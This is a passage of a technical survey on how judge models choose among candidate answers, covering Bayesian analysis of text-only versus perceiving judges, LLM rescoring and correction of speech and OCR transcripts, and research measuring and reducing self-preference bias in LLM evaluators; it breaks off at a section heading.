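Consider yes/no questions about images. Model A answers 80% of them correctly and model B 70%, and their errors are independent.

| Outcome | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 |
| Only A right | 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24 |
| Only B right | 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14 |
| Both wrong | 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 |

The disagreement set is 38% of the questions, and A is right on 0.24/0.38, or 63%, of it. A text-only judge given the two accuracies but no prior should therefore always choose A's answer. The system then answers 0.56 + 0.24 = 80% of the questions correctly, the same as A alone.

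A prior can change which answer the judge should pick. Suppose the wording of a question alone gives B's answer a probability of 0.7. The weight of A's answer is then 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.072, and the weight of B's is 0.7 × 0.14 = 0.098. The probability that A is right falls to 0.072/0.170, or 42%, so the judge should pick B's answer even though A is the better model. The judge should pick B's answer whenever its prior exceeds 0.63.

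Suppose every question has an expected answer that is correct 70% of the time, and sometimes A gives it and sometimes B does. A judge following the rule picks the expected answer at every disagreement and is right 70% of the time, which raises the system's accuracy from 80% to about 83%. This gain assumes that A and B are as accurate when the expected answer is wrong as when it is correct. That assumption fails if they rely on the same prior as the judge.

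Now replace the text-only judge with a perceiving judge that reads the image for itself, correctly 80% of the time, and whose errors are independent of A's and B's. One of the two candidates always matches its reading, so it scores 80% on the disagreement set. A perceiving judge that always repeats A's reading scores only 63%. If the judge repeats A's reading a fraction *r* of the time and otherwise reads the image independently, its score is

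0.63*r* + 0.80(1 − *r*)

A text-only judge that reaches 70% beats it only when *r* exceeds about 0.59.

A judge with *r* = 0.59 copies A a lot. It would agree with A on about 87% of yes/no questions, while two independent readers who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68%. Without a useful prior, the text-only judge stays at 63% and can't beat this perceiving judge at any value of *r* (at *r* = 1 the two tie).

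But the comparison also depends on how accurately the perceiving judge reads the image or speech. If its independent readings were right only 65% of the time and it always followed them, the text-only judge with the 70% prior would be more accurate at every *r*. So a text-only judge is more accurate only if it has a prior or a track record that is informative on the disagreement set, and the perceiving judge either reads badly or shares most of its errors with a candidate model.

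### Choosing among transcripts

Speech recognition has long used a rule of this kind. A recogniser turns a recording into a list of likely transcripts, and a separate language model helps to choose among them, a step known as rescoring. Yang, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Meet Speech*, give the formula as

*Y*\* = argmax [(1 − λ) log *p*_AM(*Y* | *X*) + λ log *p*_LLM(*Y*)]

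Here *X* is the recording and *Y* is any transcript on the list. The acoustic score, *p*_AM, measures how well the transcript fits the sound, and *p*_LLM measures how probable it is as language. The weight λ balances the two. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the formula resembles the rule above, with the language-model score as the prior.

The resemblance is not exact, because a modern recogniser has also learned which sentences are common. Its acoustic score already contains a language prior, and rescoring counts that prior again. *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (Peyghan, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that estimate the recogniser's internal language model and subtract its score before adding the new language model's score. Answers from vision-language models contain priors too, but a judge that gets only the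 answers has no score to subtract from.

At λ = 1 the acoustic term disappears, and the rule picks the transcript that is most probable as a sentence. Li and Niehues (2025), in *In-context Language Learning for Endangered Languages in Speech Recognition*, measured the effect in four languages that their language model, Llama 3 8B, had not learned in training. They put sample sentences in the prompt to give the model some knowledge of each language. The model then chose among the ten transcripts with the best acoustic scores. The table gives word error rates in per cent, where lower is better.

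| Language | Acoustic score only | Language-model score only | Both scores | Model asked to pick | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khinalug | 42.12 | 42.30 | 42.12 | 45.16 | 36.50 |
| Kichwa | 17.31 | 17.05 | 17.15 | 33.54 | 12.42 |
| Mboshi | 31.14 | 34.11 | 30.64 | 38.42 | 22.72 |
| Japhug | 23.94 | 23.90 | 23.86 | 26.36 | 20.07 |

The loss is clearest in Mboshi. Without the acoustic score, the language model's choices were three points worse than the recogniser's own first choice, and with it they were slightly better. In the other three languages the acoustic score made almost no difference, and in Kichwa leaving it out helped a little. One reason may be that the sound had already determined which ten transcripts were on the list.

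Asking Llama to pick a transcript, which is how a text-only judge usually works, gave the worst result in every language. But Llama had only a few sample sentences to learn from, so its prior was unusually poor.

A stronger prior gives better results. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (Hao, Amooie and colleagues, 2026) tested several language models on West Frisian, which has about 400,000 speakers in the north of the Netherlands. Choosing among a recogniser's five best transcripts, GPT-5.1 cut the word error rate from 13.5% to 12.1%, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B raised it to 14.7%. The best possible choices would have reached 9.6%, so GPT-5.1 achieved just over a third of the available improvement. A simple statistical language model built into the recogniser's search did as well as GPT-5.1.

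When GPT-5.1 could write its own transcript instead of choosing one, the error rate fell to 8.9%, lower than even the best choices from the list would have given. In a sentence about twenty people at an information evening, all five transcripts split the word *ynformaasjejûn* in two, but GPT-5.1 wrote it correctly. To rule out memorisation, Hao and colleagues also recorded sentences that had never appeared online. On these, rewriting cut the error rate from 21.1% to 13.8%.

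This is consistent with the information limit. GPT-5.1 had a better model of Frisian than the recogniser did, but it recovered nothing from the recordings that was missing from the transcripts. The test also suited its prior towards well-formed Frisian, because the speakers read written sentences aloud, so the correct transcript was nearly always well-formed.

A judge can use the same ability indirectly. *ASR Error Correction using Large Language Models* (2024) reports that having ChatGPT write a corrected transcript and then choosing the candidate closest to it worked better than asking ChatGPT to pick a candidate.

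Correcting a transcript from its text alone helps less as the speech recogniser improves. In *Towards interfacing large language models with ASR systems* (2024), GPT-3.5 corrected the output of three sizes of the recogniser Whisper on clean speech. The word error rate fell from 8.51% to 6.65% for the smallest and from 4.12% to 3.50% for the medium one, but rose from 3.11% to 3.34% for the largest. When a recogniser gets 97% of the words right, a surprising word in its output is more likely to be what the speaker said than when the recogniser is less accurate. A newer model than GPT-3.5 might do less damage, but this change in likelihood applies to any corrector.

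### Combining several recognisers

The closest parallel to judging candidate models is fusion, where a language model receives transcripts from several recognisers and produces a single one. Prakash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Better Pseudo-labeling with Multi-ASR Fusion and Error Correction by SpeechLLM*, combined three recognisers in three ways: by a word-by-word vote, with a text-only language model, and with a model that also received the audio. They fine-tuned both models on the same conversations about banking, insurance, retail and telecoms. These are some of the word error rates, in per cent:

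| Test recordings | Best single recogniser | Vote | Text-only model | Model with audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking conversations | 13.38 | 13.85 | 11.67 | 10.45 |
| Medical call centre | 12.04 | 12.92 | 11.39 | 9.85 |
| Telecoms call centre | 14.47 | 14.76 | 14.60 | 13.57 |
| Mixed topics (GigaSpeech) | 13.32 | 12.99 | 12.10 | 11.75 |
| Clean audiobooks (LibriSpeech) | 1.74 | 2.22 | 2.96 | 2.26 |

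The text-only model helped most on banking conversations, which came from the same collection as its training data. From that data it could learn both how people talk in such calls and which errors each recogniser tends to make. On audiobooks it did worse than the simple vote and much worse than the best recogniser, Nemo Parakeet. Prakash and colleagues explain that Nemo had trained on LibriSpeech, which made it far more accurate on audiobooks than on phone calls. A judge that had learned from phone calls how reliable Nemo is would give its audiobook transcripts too little weight.

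Audio reduced errors further on all but one test set, where the text-only model was better by 0.08 points. But the model with audio was Qwen2-Audio and the text-only model was Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, so part of the difference may come from the models rather than the audio.

In another study, a language model's merged transcripts had more errors than those of the best single recogniser. *KIT's Offline Speech Translation and Instruction Following Submission for IWSLT 2025* (Koneru, Züfle and colleagues, 2025) describes the speech-translation system that the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) entered in IWSLT, an annual competition. The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to merge transcripts from four recognisers, using long stretches of text so that it could take context into account. The merged transcripts had a word error rate of 17.03% on television series, against 16.62% for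 the best recogniser, and 10.77% on scientific talks, against 9.71%.

Phi-4 was the best recogniser on the talks but the worst on television, with 20.64%. Merging the transcripts protected against choosing the wrong recogniser but was less accurate than choosing the right one. To match that accuracy, Llama would have had to work out from the text which recogniser was reliable for each recording.

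The merged transcripts led to slightly better German translations than the transcripts from Whisper v3, the recogniser used for comparison. This was true on television series even though Whisper had a lower word error rate there. Koneru and colleagues suspect that punctuation and capital letters, which word error rate ignores, matter for translation. A text-only model can be expected to handle these well because they are features of written language.

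Text can supply some of the missing acoustic information. *LLM-based Generative Error Correction for Rare Words* (2025) improved the correction of rare words in English and Japanese by adding simplified phonetic readings to the prompt. These readings improve the likelihood in the rule by helping the language model identify which words sound alike, and so which mistakes a recogniser is likely to make. They do not show what the speaker said, because they come from the transcript and not from the recording.

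### When the true text is unlikely

A good transcript may contain ungrammatical sentences. The guidelines in *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a project covering more than 1,600 languages, require transcribers to leave speakers' grammatical mistakes uncorrected and to write down false starts. Language models tend to clean these up, and *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) lists grammar correction among the unwanted changes they make to transcripts.

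*Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model introduces errors into correct transcripts when it edits them without the audio, and how much the audio prevents this. Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribed recordings and then corrected its own drafts, once with the audio and once without. Without the audio, it introduced errors into 31.9% of the correct drafts for synthetic Russian speech, 16.3% for Russian audiobooks and 12.8% for English medical dictation. With the audio, the rates were 1.0% to 2.6%. In one case, it changed the correct phrase "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing" only when it lacked the audio.

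Most of this did not show up in the word error rate. The two versions had nearly the same overall rate on the audiobooks and the dictation because the text-only version also corrected more mistakes. It changed "forxa" to "forxiga", the correct name of a drug, while the version with audio left the mistake in place. The same prior led to both "loss of hearing" and "forxiga", and the transcript alone did not show which change was right.

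The results differed when Gemini corrected a separate recogniser's output. With the audio, it still introduced fewer errors than without it, but it also corrected more of the recogniser's mistakes. Only the version with audio changed "see you soon" to the correct "seizure". Gemini changed the misrecognised drug name "oxyconosol" to "oxycontin" without the audio and to the correct "oxiconazole" with it.

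The two versions had different instructions, so not all of the difference comes from the audio. The text-only prompts were stricter about leaving words unchanged, which makes the damage more striking but may explain some of the missed repairs. Voxtral, an open model that rarely edits transcripts, did not show the same pattern. The danger therefore comes from a model's readiness to change unlikely text, which varies between models.

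Printed text allows a cleaner test because researchers can control exactly what is on the page. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, altered about 5% of the characters in 1,455 documents in English, Chinese and Korean. They shuffled letters within words, replaced letters with similar-looking ones, or replaced whole words with random letters, and every altered word was legible. Then they asked 15 systems to extract the text.

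On the English documents, the alterations raised the word error rate of traditional text recognisers by at most 0.72 percentage points. The rate rose by 0.1 to 3.4 points for vision-language models specialised in reading documents, and by 0.6 to 3.4 points for most general-purpose ones, with a worst case of 6.9. But it rose by at most 0.23 points for Gemini 3 Flash, so a strong language model does not necessarily override the visual input.

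Not all of these errors came from restoring the original word, so Lee and colleagues highlighted one word on each page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model gave the original spelling for 4.9% of shuffled words and 6.0% of words with look-alike letters, but for none of the words made of random letters. The rate was 8% to 10% for shuffled words of four to six letters and zero for those of eight or more. The model seems to replace the printed spelling with the original only when the altered word is still close to a familiar one.

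Suppose two models that saw the page disagree about a word, one writing "prbolem" and the other "problem", and a text-only judge has to choose. The prior strongly favours "problem", but the likelihood favours "prbolem". Say that a word that should be "problem" is printed as "prbolem" once in 1,000 times, and that a model silently corrects it 5% of the time. A misprint followed by a silent correction then occurs about once in 20,000 times. If a model looking at a correctly printed "problem" writes "prbolem" less often than that, the strange spelling is the better choice. Such errors probably are rarer, since swapping two letters isn't a typical misreading.

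A candidate's oddness can thus be evidence that it is correct, because a model would be unlikely to produce odd text that wasn't on the page. A judge that compares only plausibility will miss this. The corrections to "loss of hearing" and "oxycontin" suggest that language models often judge by plausibility, even when instructed to leave doubtful words alone.

Older printed texts give even larger effects. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) compared five open vision-language models with two traditional recognisers on text from Ancient Greek and Arabic editions. Altering characters raised the vision-language models' character error rates by 12.6 to 42.5 percentage points in Greek and by 10.6 to 26.2 points in Arabic, but raised the traditional recognisers' rates by only 2.5 to 6.1 points. Changing the order of words had little effect. In an example with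 modern text in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), DeepSeek-OCR and a large Qwen model read natural text perfectly but recognised hardly any random words.

Karamolegkou and colleagues consider two possible causes. The models may be repairing the text, or they may have more trouble reading unfamiliar sequences of characters. To separate the two, they measured how much the image contributed to each piece of the output on the Greek pages. When olmOCR wrongly substituted one real word for another, the image had contributed less than it did to ordinary misreadings, which is consistent with guessing from context. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the image had contributed more to these substitutions than to ordinary misreadings.

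They also had a language model correct the transcripts of the unaltered pages without seeing the pages. The same procedure improved the output of four of the seven systems in Greek and worsened the output of six of the seven in Arabic. The largest improvement in Greek was 0.9 points, for a traditional recogniser, while in Arabic the correction added 2.4 points to the error rate of Qwen3-VL-8B. Anyone using such a corrector on a new collection would first need some pages with known transcripts to check whether it helps.

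## Self-preference and how much of it is real

Much of the argument for a text-only judge rests on the known tendency of language-model judges to choose answers they wrote themselves. If the model that read the water meter as 746.15 also acts as judge, it may vote for 746.15 because it favours its own answer or because it correctly judges the reading to be right, and we can't tell which from the vote alone.

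Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output more than its quality justifies. An answer is the judge's own if the same underlying model wrote it, even in a separate conversation with different instructions. If a multimodal model answers a question about a photograph and later judges the candidate answers without seeing the photograph, it is a text-only judge, but one of the candidates is still its own.

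To put a number on this, let SP be the average probability that a judge votes for its own answer over a rival's, and let Acc be the share of questions on which its own answer really is better. Then

bias = SP − Acc

If a judge's answers are better on 80% of the questions (Acc) and it votes for itself 80% of the time (SP), its bias is zero. If it instead votes for itself 90% of the time, its bias is 10 percentage points. SP can be calculated from the judge's votes alone, but Acc requires knowing which answer is better, and the early experiments lacked a good way to determine that.

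### The news summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles from two collections, XSUM, which calls for a single sentence, and CNN/DailyMail, which calls for three or four short highlights. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person. A separate test measured self-recognition by having the model identify which of the two summaries it had written. The scores below are probabilities averaged over both orders of presentation, and 0.5 means no preference or no recognition.

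| Judge | XSUM: prefers own | XSUM: recognises own | CNN: prefers own | CNN: recognises own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.705 | 0.672 | 0.912 | 0.747 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.582 | 0.535 | 0.431 | 0.481 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.511 | 0.514 | 0.505 | 0.505 |

Only GPT-4 clearly preferred its own summaries in both collections, and it was also the best at recognising them. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that recognition causes the preference. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 500 articles to recognise its own XSUM summaries. Its recognition score on new articles rose from 0.535 to 0.896, and its preference score rose from 0.582 to 0.898. Across many such runs, the relationship between the two scores was close to linear.

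They also fine-tuned the models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary, and these models fell on the same line. After GPT-3.5 had learned to pick the longer of two CNN summaries, it scored 0.169 on recognition and 0.188 on preference. These similar scores suggest that the model had learned one rule for choosing between summaries and applied it to both questions. If so, the straight line is weaker evidence that recognition causes preference than it seems.

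The larger problem is that GPT-4 may have written better summaries. When Panickssery and colleagues had people compare the models' summaries, people preferred GPT-4's to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was stronger than that. But these percentages are averages, so they don't show which summary was better in any given pair, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge. Their best indirect evidence that quality doesn't fully explain self-preference is that for some pairs of models, the two self-preference scores add up to more than 1. If one model picks its own summaries 70% of the time and the other picks its own 60% of the time, they can't both be right every time.

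Many of the votes also depended on the order of the summaries. Changing the order reversed GPT-4's preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%. A judge that reverses this often has little consistent preference for any summaries, including its own.

### Gold judgments and the DBG score

An obvious correction is to compare the judge's votes with those of better-placed judges that wrote neither answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, did this with three strong models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The majority vote of the three is the gold judgment. Their reasoning starts from a simple model of a judge's choice:

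*P*(judge prefers its own answer) = σ(δ + *b*)

Here δ is the difference in quality between the judge's answer and the rival's, *b* is the judge's favour for its own answer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A win rate alone can't separate a large δ from a large *b*. An unbiased judge would prefer the answer with probability σ(δ), so they measure

DBG = average of [σ(δ + *b*) − σ(δ)]

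Self-preference is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that the gold judges give those answers.

The correction can reverse a conclusion about self-preference. When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B, it gave itself 52.3% of the wins. This was more than the 50.0% Llama gave it, which alone would suggest self-preference, but less than the 54.5% the gold judges gave it. If anything, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers.

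Gold judgments are still made by language models. On 100 instructions where people also compared the answers, the overall win rates were close (66% from the gold judges and 63% from people), but the gold judges and people picked the same winner only 74% of the time.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses tasks whose answers can be checked against a known solution. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but much of this preference was justified because their answers were more often correct. Harmful self-preference, in which the judge chooses its own wrong answer over a better one, persisted mainly on items where the judge had performed poorly.

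That last finding may mean that the judge favors a wrong answer because the answer is its own, or that it can't tell right answers from wrong ones on a question it couldn't answer. Krumdick and colleagues' judges, described earlier, also agreed less with human annotators on questions the judges had answered incorrectly, whoever had written the responses.

The DBG score can't separate these explanations either. Chen and colleagues found a score of 41.7% for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 2.1% for the 14-billion-parameter version, and concluded that larger models have less self-preference. But a judge that picks winners at random gives its own answers half the wins. If those answers should win only 8% of the time, its DBG score is 42%, even though it doesn't favour itself.

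### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, take the bias apart to show where a coin-tossing judge gets its score. Let *U* be the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse than the rival's, and *L* the same probability when its answer is better. The total vote for itself is SP = Acc × *L* + (1 − Acc) × *U*. Subtracting Acc gives

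bias = (1 − Acc) × *U* − Acc × (1 − *L*)

The term (1 − Acc) × *U* is unearned credit, the votes a judge gives its own answers when they are worse. The term Acc × (1 − *L*) is unrecognised merit, the votes it does not give its own answers when they are better.

For a judge that picks by coin toss, *U* and *L* are both 0.5. If the judge's own answers are better only 20% of the time, its bias is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3, which looks like strong self-preference. If they are better 80% of the time, its bias is −0.3, which looks like a strong bias against its own answers, even though it still picks at random. The two terms can also cancel, so a judge with zero bias may still make many mistakes in both directions.

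Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on *U*, since any undeserved favour for the judge's own answers must show up there. But *U* covers only questions the judge answered badly, and it is also most likely to judge badly on those questions. To find out how much of *U* is self-preference, they needed to know how the judge would have voted if someone else had written the wrong answer.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

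Their test works on one question at a time. Take a question that the judge answered wrongly and a rival answered correctly, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer. Then find another model that also got the question wrong, put its answer in place of the judge's, keep the rival's answer, and ask again. The judge has no answer of its own in the second comparison. If it votes for the other model's wrong answer just as often, it was not favouring its own. The self-preference that remains is

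vote for own wrong answer − vote for another model's wrong answer

averaged over the questions. Where several other models had failed, Roytburg and colleagues averaged over all of them. They also asked for every verdict in both orders. On open-ended tasks, where no answer is simply wrong, they used answers that other language models, acting as neutral judges, had rated worse than the rival's.

The test was applied to four earlier lines of research, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. It covered 16 models, 9 datasets and 37,448 pairs of answers. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference was due to evaluator uncertainty, meaning the judge's general difficulty with such questions.

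The results behind this average vary widely. On QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension, Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own wrong answers 30.0% of the time. Subtracting its votes for other models' wrong answers left −6.5 points, meaning Qwen was more willing to accept other models' wrong answers than its own. On AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions, Gemma-2-9B voted for its own inferior answers 43.5% of the time. The same subtraction left 22.9 points, so about half of Gemma's apparent self-preference was real.

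Results like Qwen's count as reductions of more than 100%, which raises the average, so 89.6% shouldn't be used as the discount for any particular judge. The abstract and introduction of the final version differ slightly on how many of the earlier results survive. The abstract reports that 51% stay statistically significant, while the introduction reports that 50% lose significance and that 44% show no bias or a negative one. About half of the earlier results therefore hold up, usually with a much smaller effect.

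The size of the judge has an effect that isn't visible in the uncorrected figures. The table shows, in percentages, how Qwen2.5 judges voted on AlpacaEval when the rival, Llama 3.1 70B, had the better answer. The middle column is derived from the other two.

| Size of judge | Votes for own worse answer | Votes for other models' worse answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
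| 1.5 billion | 48.7 | 49.1 | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4 | 43.7 | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 35.8 | 32.5 | 3.3 |
| 14 billion | 24.9 | 15.7 | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3 | 10.4 | 11.9 |

The smallest model judged at random. Larger judges accept worse answers less often, whichever model wrote them, but they improve more on other models' answers than on their own. Real self-preference therefore rises with size, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues concluded. The 32-billion-parameter model is still a far better judge than the smallest one, even of its own answers, so choosing the judge with the least self-preference here would mean choosing the least accurate one.

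The amount of self-preference that remained after the correction also varied by task. On competition mathematics, the correction removed nearly all of it on average, although 20.0 of Qwen2.5-72B's original 54.1 points remained. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a significant excess remained for seven of the 11 judges. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that training may have given models a preference for certain ways of arguing, and that this preference affects their verdicts.

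### How far the correction can be trusted

The test depends on the replacement answer being as bad as the judge's own. Both lose to the rival, but possibly by different margins. This could explain the most extreme results, which come from a repeat of the news-summary experiment. GPT-4 voted for its own losing XSUM summaries 47.2% of the time, but for other models' losing summaries about 70% of the time. The replacements came from later models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and may well have been better than GPT-4's losing summaries. GPT-5 judged which summaries had lost, so those labels also depend on a language model's judgment.

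This worry is smaller on tasks with definite answers. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got similar but less precise results. If the remaining excess came only from judges favouring whatever matches their own predictions, this analysis should have removed it, because these replacements match the judge's prediction as well as its own response does.

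Most of the votes for wrong answers fall under "evaluator uncertainty", a broad name for anything that leads a judge to accept another model's wrong answer. This includes guessing, a preference for long answers, and misconceptions that the judge shares with the other model. The spread of the judge's votes was similar whether it was judging its own answers or a replacement's (a correlation of 0.85), which is consistent with the difficulty lying in the question but doesn't show that the errors are random.

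Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, reach a compatible result by comparing answers of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 instructions from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their scores differed by no more than 0.25. They then measured how often each judge chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer in both orders when other models had written both answers.

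Eight of the 20 judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of the equal pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. Both picked the better answer at least 84% of the time when the difference was large, so neither was a poor judge.

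The result depends on which answers GPT-5 and Gemini rate as equal. If LongCat's answers had a merit that raised LongCat's scores but not those of the other two, LongCat would look biased. Still, nine judges favour other models' answers over their own, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency of language models to favour themselves.

### The effect of saying who wrote what

A judge can also learn from a label who wrote an answer. Panickssery and colleagues labelled each summary with an author's name, sometimes the correct one and sometimes with the names swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was 0.73 with correct names and 0.32 with swapped ones, so it mostly followed the name. On the longer CNN summaries, swapping the names lowered the preference only from 0.94 to 0.89.

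Names of real models carry reputations, however, and summaries have a recognisable style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed both cues. They gave ten models a fixed list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as events and characters, and asked each to choose the 20 most useful for a story. The judges then rated these selections. No model had written any of the text, but a simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

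Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, Chae and colleagues found a self-preference effect of 0.003 points, effectively zero. This estimate excludes two judges that gave almost everything the same one or two scores. With them included, the effect was 0.18 points in the simple model, but it was no longer significant when the analysis let the effect vary from judge to judge.

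Labels affected scores much more than actual authorship did. Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had rated almost equally and presented each one twice, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised the score by 0.43 points on average, while actual authorship changed it by only 0.02. Most judges raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another model's, but GPT-5.5 did only the second.

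The effect also appeared with research proposals, though less evenly. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale and lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1.

This matters for systems like Cola, whose prompt labels every caption and answer with a model's name. If the coordinator is also one of the named models, the label may sway it even if it doesn't recognise the text as its own. Removing the names would also remove information that Cola's coordinator used to learn which model to trust. A fixed code such as "model A" would let a judge track each model's record without revealing which answers are its own.

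### Fixed criteria do not remove the problem

A judge has less room for favouritism if it must check an answer against a list of definite requirements. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with requirements that a computer program can verify, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether a piece of code passes a given test. They looked at requirements that an answer had failed and measured how often the judge wrongly marked them as met:

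ratio = error rate on the judge's own answers / average error rate on unrelated models' answers

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On simple instructions such as the one about commas, most of the 12 judges scored slightly above 1, but only two of them significantly. On code, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20.15 (interval 16.6 to 24.6). It was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but its few errors disproportionately involved its own code.

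GPT-5's ratio could reflect self-preference or the difficulty of the questions. Pombal and colleagues grouped the code by how often all 12 judges misjudged it, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in every group except the easiest, where it was zero. This controls for code that is hard to judge in general, but not for code that is hard for GPT-5 in particular. When GPT-5's program fails a test, GPT-5 has usually misunderstood something, and it may well repeat the misunderstanding when it checks the program. Other models also fail many tests that GPT-5 could have passed, and GPT-5 should find those faults easily. A comparison like Roytburg and colleagues', using other models' code that failed the same tests as GPT-5's, would be more informative.

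On medical conversations, where the requirements leave more to opinion, GPT-5 scored its own answers more than 4 points higher on a 100-point scale than a panel of judges did, after allowing for its general leniency. Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11 extra points. Pombal and colleagues compared judging formats on the simple instructions and found the most self-preference in pairwise choice, the format a text-only judge usually uses. They suggest that a judge can identify its own answer more easily with a rival's beside it.

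### Attempts to reduce it

If judges favour text that they recognise as their own, disguising it should reduce the bias. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) replaces two words in an answer with synonyms. On reading-comprehension questions where the judge's own answer was wrong, this raised Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy from 26.78% to 33.52%, Kimi K2's from 28.84% to 32.18% and GPT-OSS 20B's from 28.28% to 31.43%. The judges were still wrong about two-thirds of the time. This is less surprising given Roytburg and colleagues' finding that, on the same kind of question, two of the three judges they tested had no excess preference for their own wrong answers. Hiding the author could hardly have corrected those judges' errors.

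Heavier rewriting reduces measured self-preference more. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same lively style, Llama 3.1 8B's DBG score fell from 18.7% to 7.2%, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 3.3% to 1.4%.

Neither method suits every kind of candidate answer. A meter reading has no synonyms, but it also has no style for a judge to recognise. A transcript does have a style, but rewriting it would change the words being judged. Disguising who wrote an answer makes most sense for longer descriptions and arguments, as long as the rewriting doesn't change the facts.

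Yang and colleagues changed the judge's task instead. The judge compares two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that wins most of these comparisons wins overall. For the four strongly self-favouring judges they tried, bias fell by 31.5% on average, and for LongCat by 69.9%. The method carries a risk for a text-only judge. Only the accuracy comparison depends on the photograph, so a well-written false description could lose on accuracy and still win overall on the other four.

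Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict has had mixed results. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that long reasoning reduces harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found, after applying their correction, that reasoning helped some judges, but Qwen models tended to favour themselves more. Yang and colleagues found that reasoning sometimes increased the bias slightly.

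Combining several judges can reduce their favouritism towards their own answers. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to adjust each judge's ratings towards the consensus of ten judges, based partly on how closely each answer resembles the one the judge would have written. Before the adjustment, judges rated themselves between 21% lower and 56% higher than the other judges did. Afterwards, the range was 15% lower to 4% higher, and the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. But Zhang and colleagues warn that if most of the judges share a bias, the consensus will contain it.

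### A judge that wrote none of the candidates

The simplest remedy is to use a judge that wrote none of the candidate answers. Such a judge can't have self-preference in the strict sense, although it may still favour related models or familiar wording. This applies equally to text-only judges and to judges that can see the image or hear the speech.

Roytburg and colleagues' replacement test measures how often a judge still picks the wrong answer when it has written neither option. On MMLU questions it had answered wrongly, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answer 62.0% of the time. When another model had written the wrong answer, Qwen still chose it over the correct one about 43% of the time. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 65.4% and about 42%. Replacing the judge's own answer reduced both error rates considerably, but they were still not far below the 50% expected from guessing.

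These judges did worst on questions they could not answer themselves, which for a strong model are a minority of MMLU. A text-only judge could answer on its own hardly any questions about a particular water meter or an unclear word in a recording, so it has to judge nearly all of them without knowing the answer.

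## Preference for related models and familiar wording

A judge that wrote none of the candidates may still be closely related to a model that wrote one. The vision-language model Eagle2-9B, for example, was built from a copy of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then trained further with images. If Eagle2-9B reads the water meter and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is the text-only judge, Eagle2-9B may still phrase its answer much as the judge would.

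A judge shows family preference when it favours a related model's answers more than their quality justifies. The most common explanation is that judges prefer text they find predictable, and a related model's text is more predictable to them.

### The likelihood account

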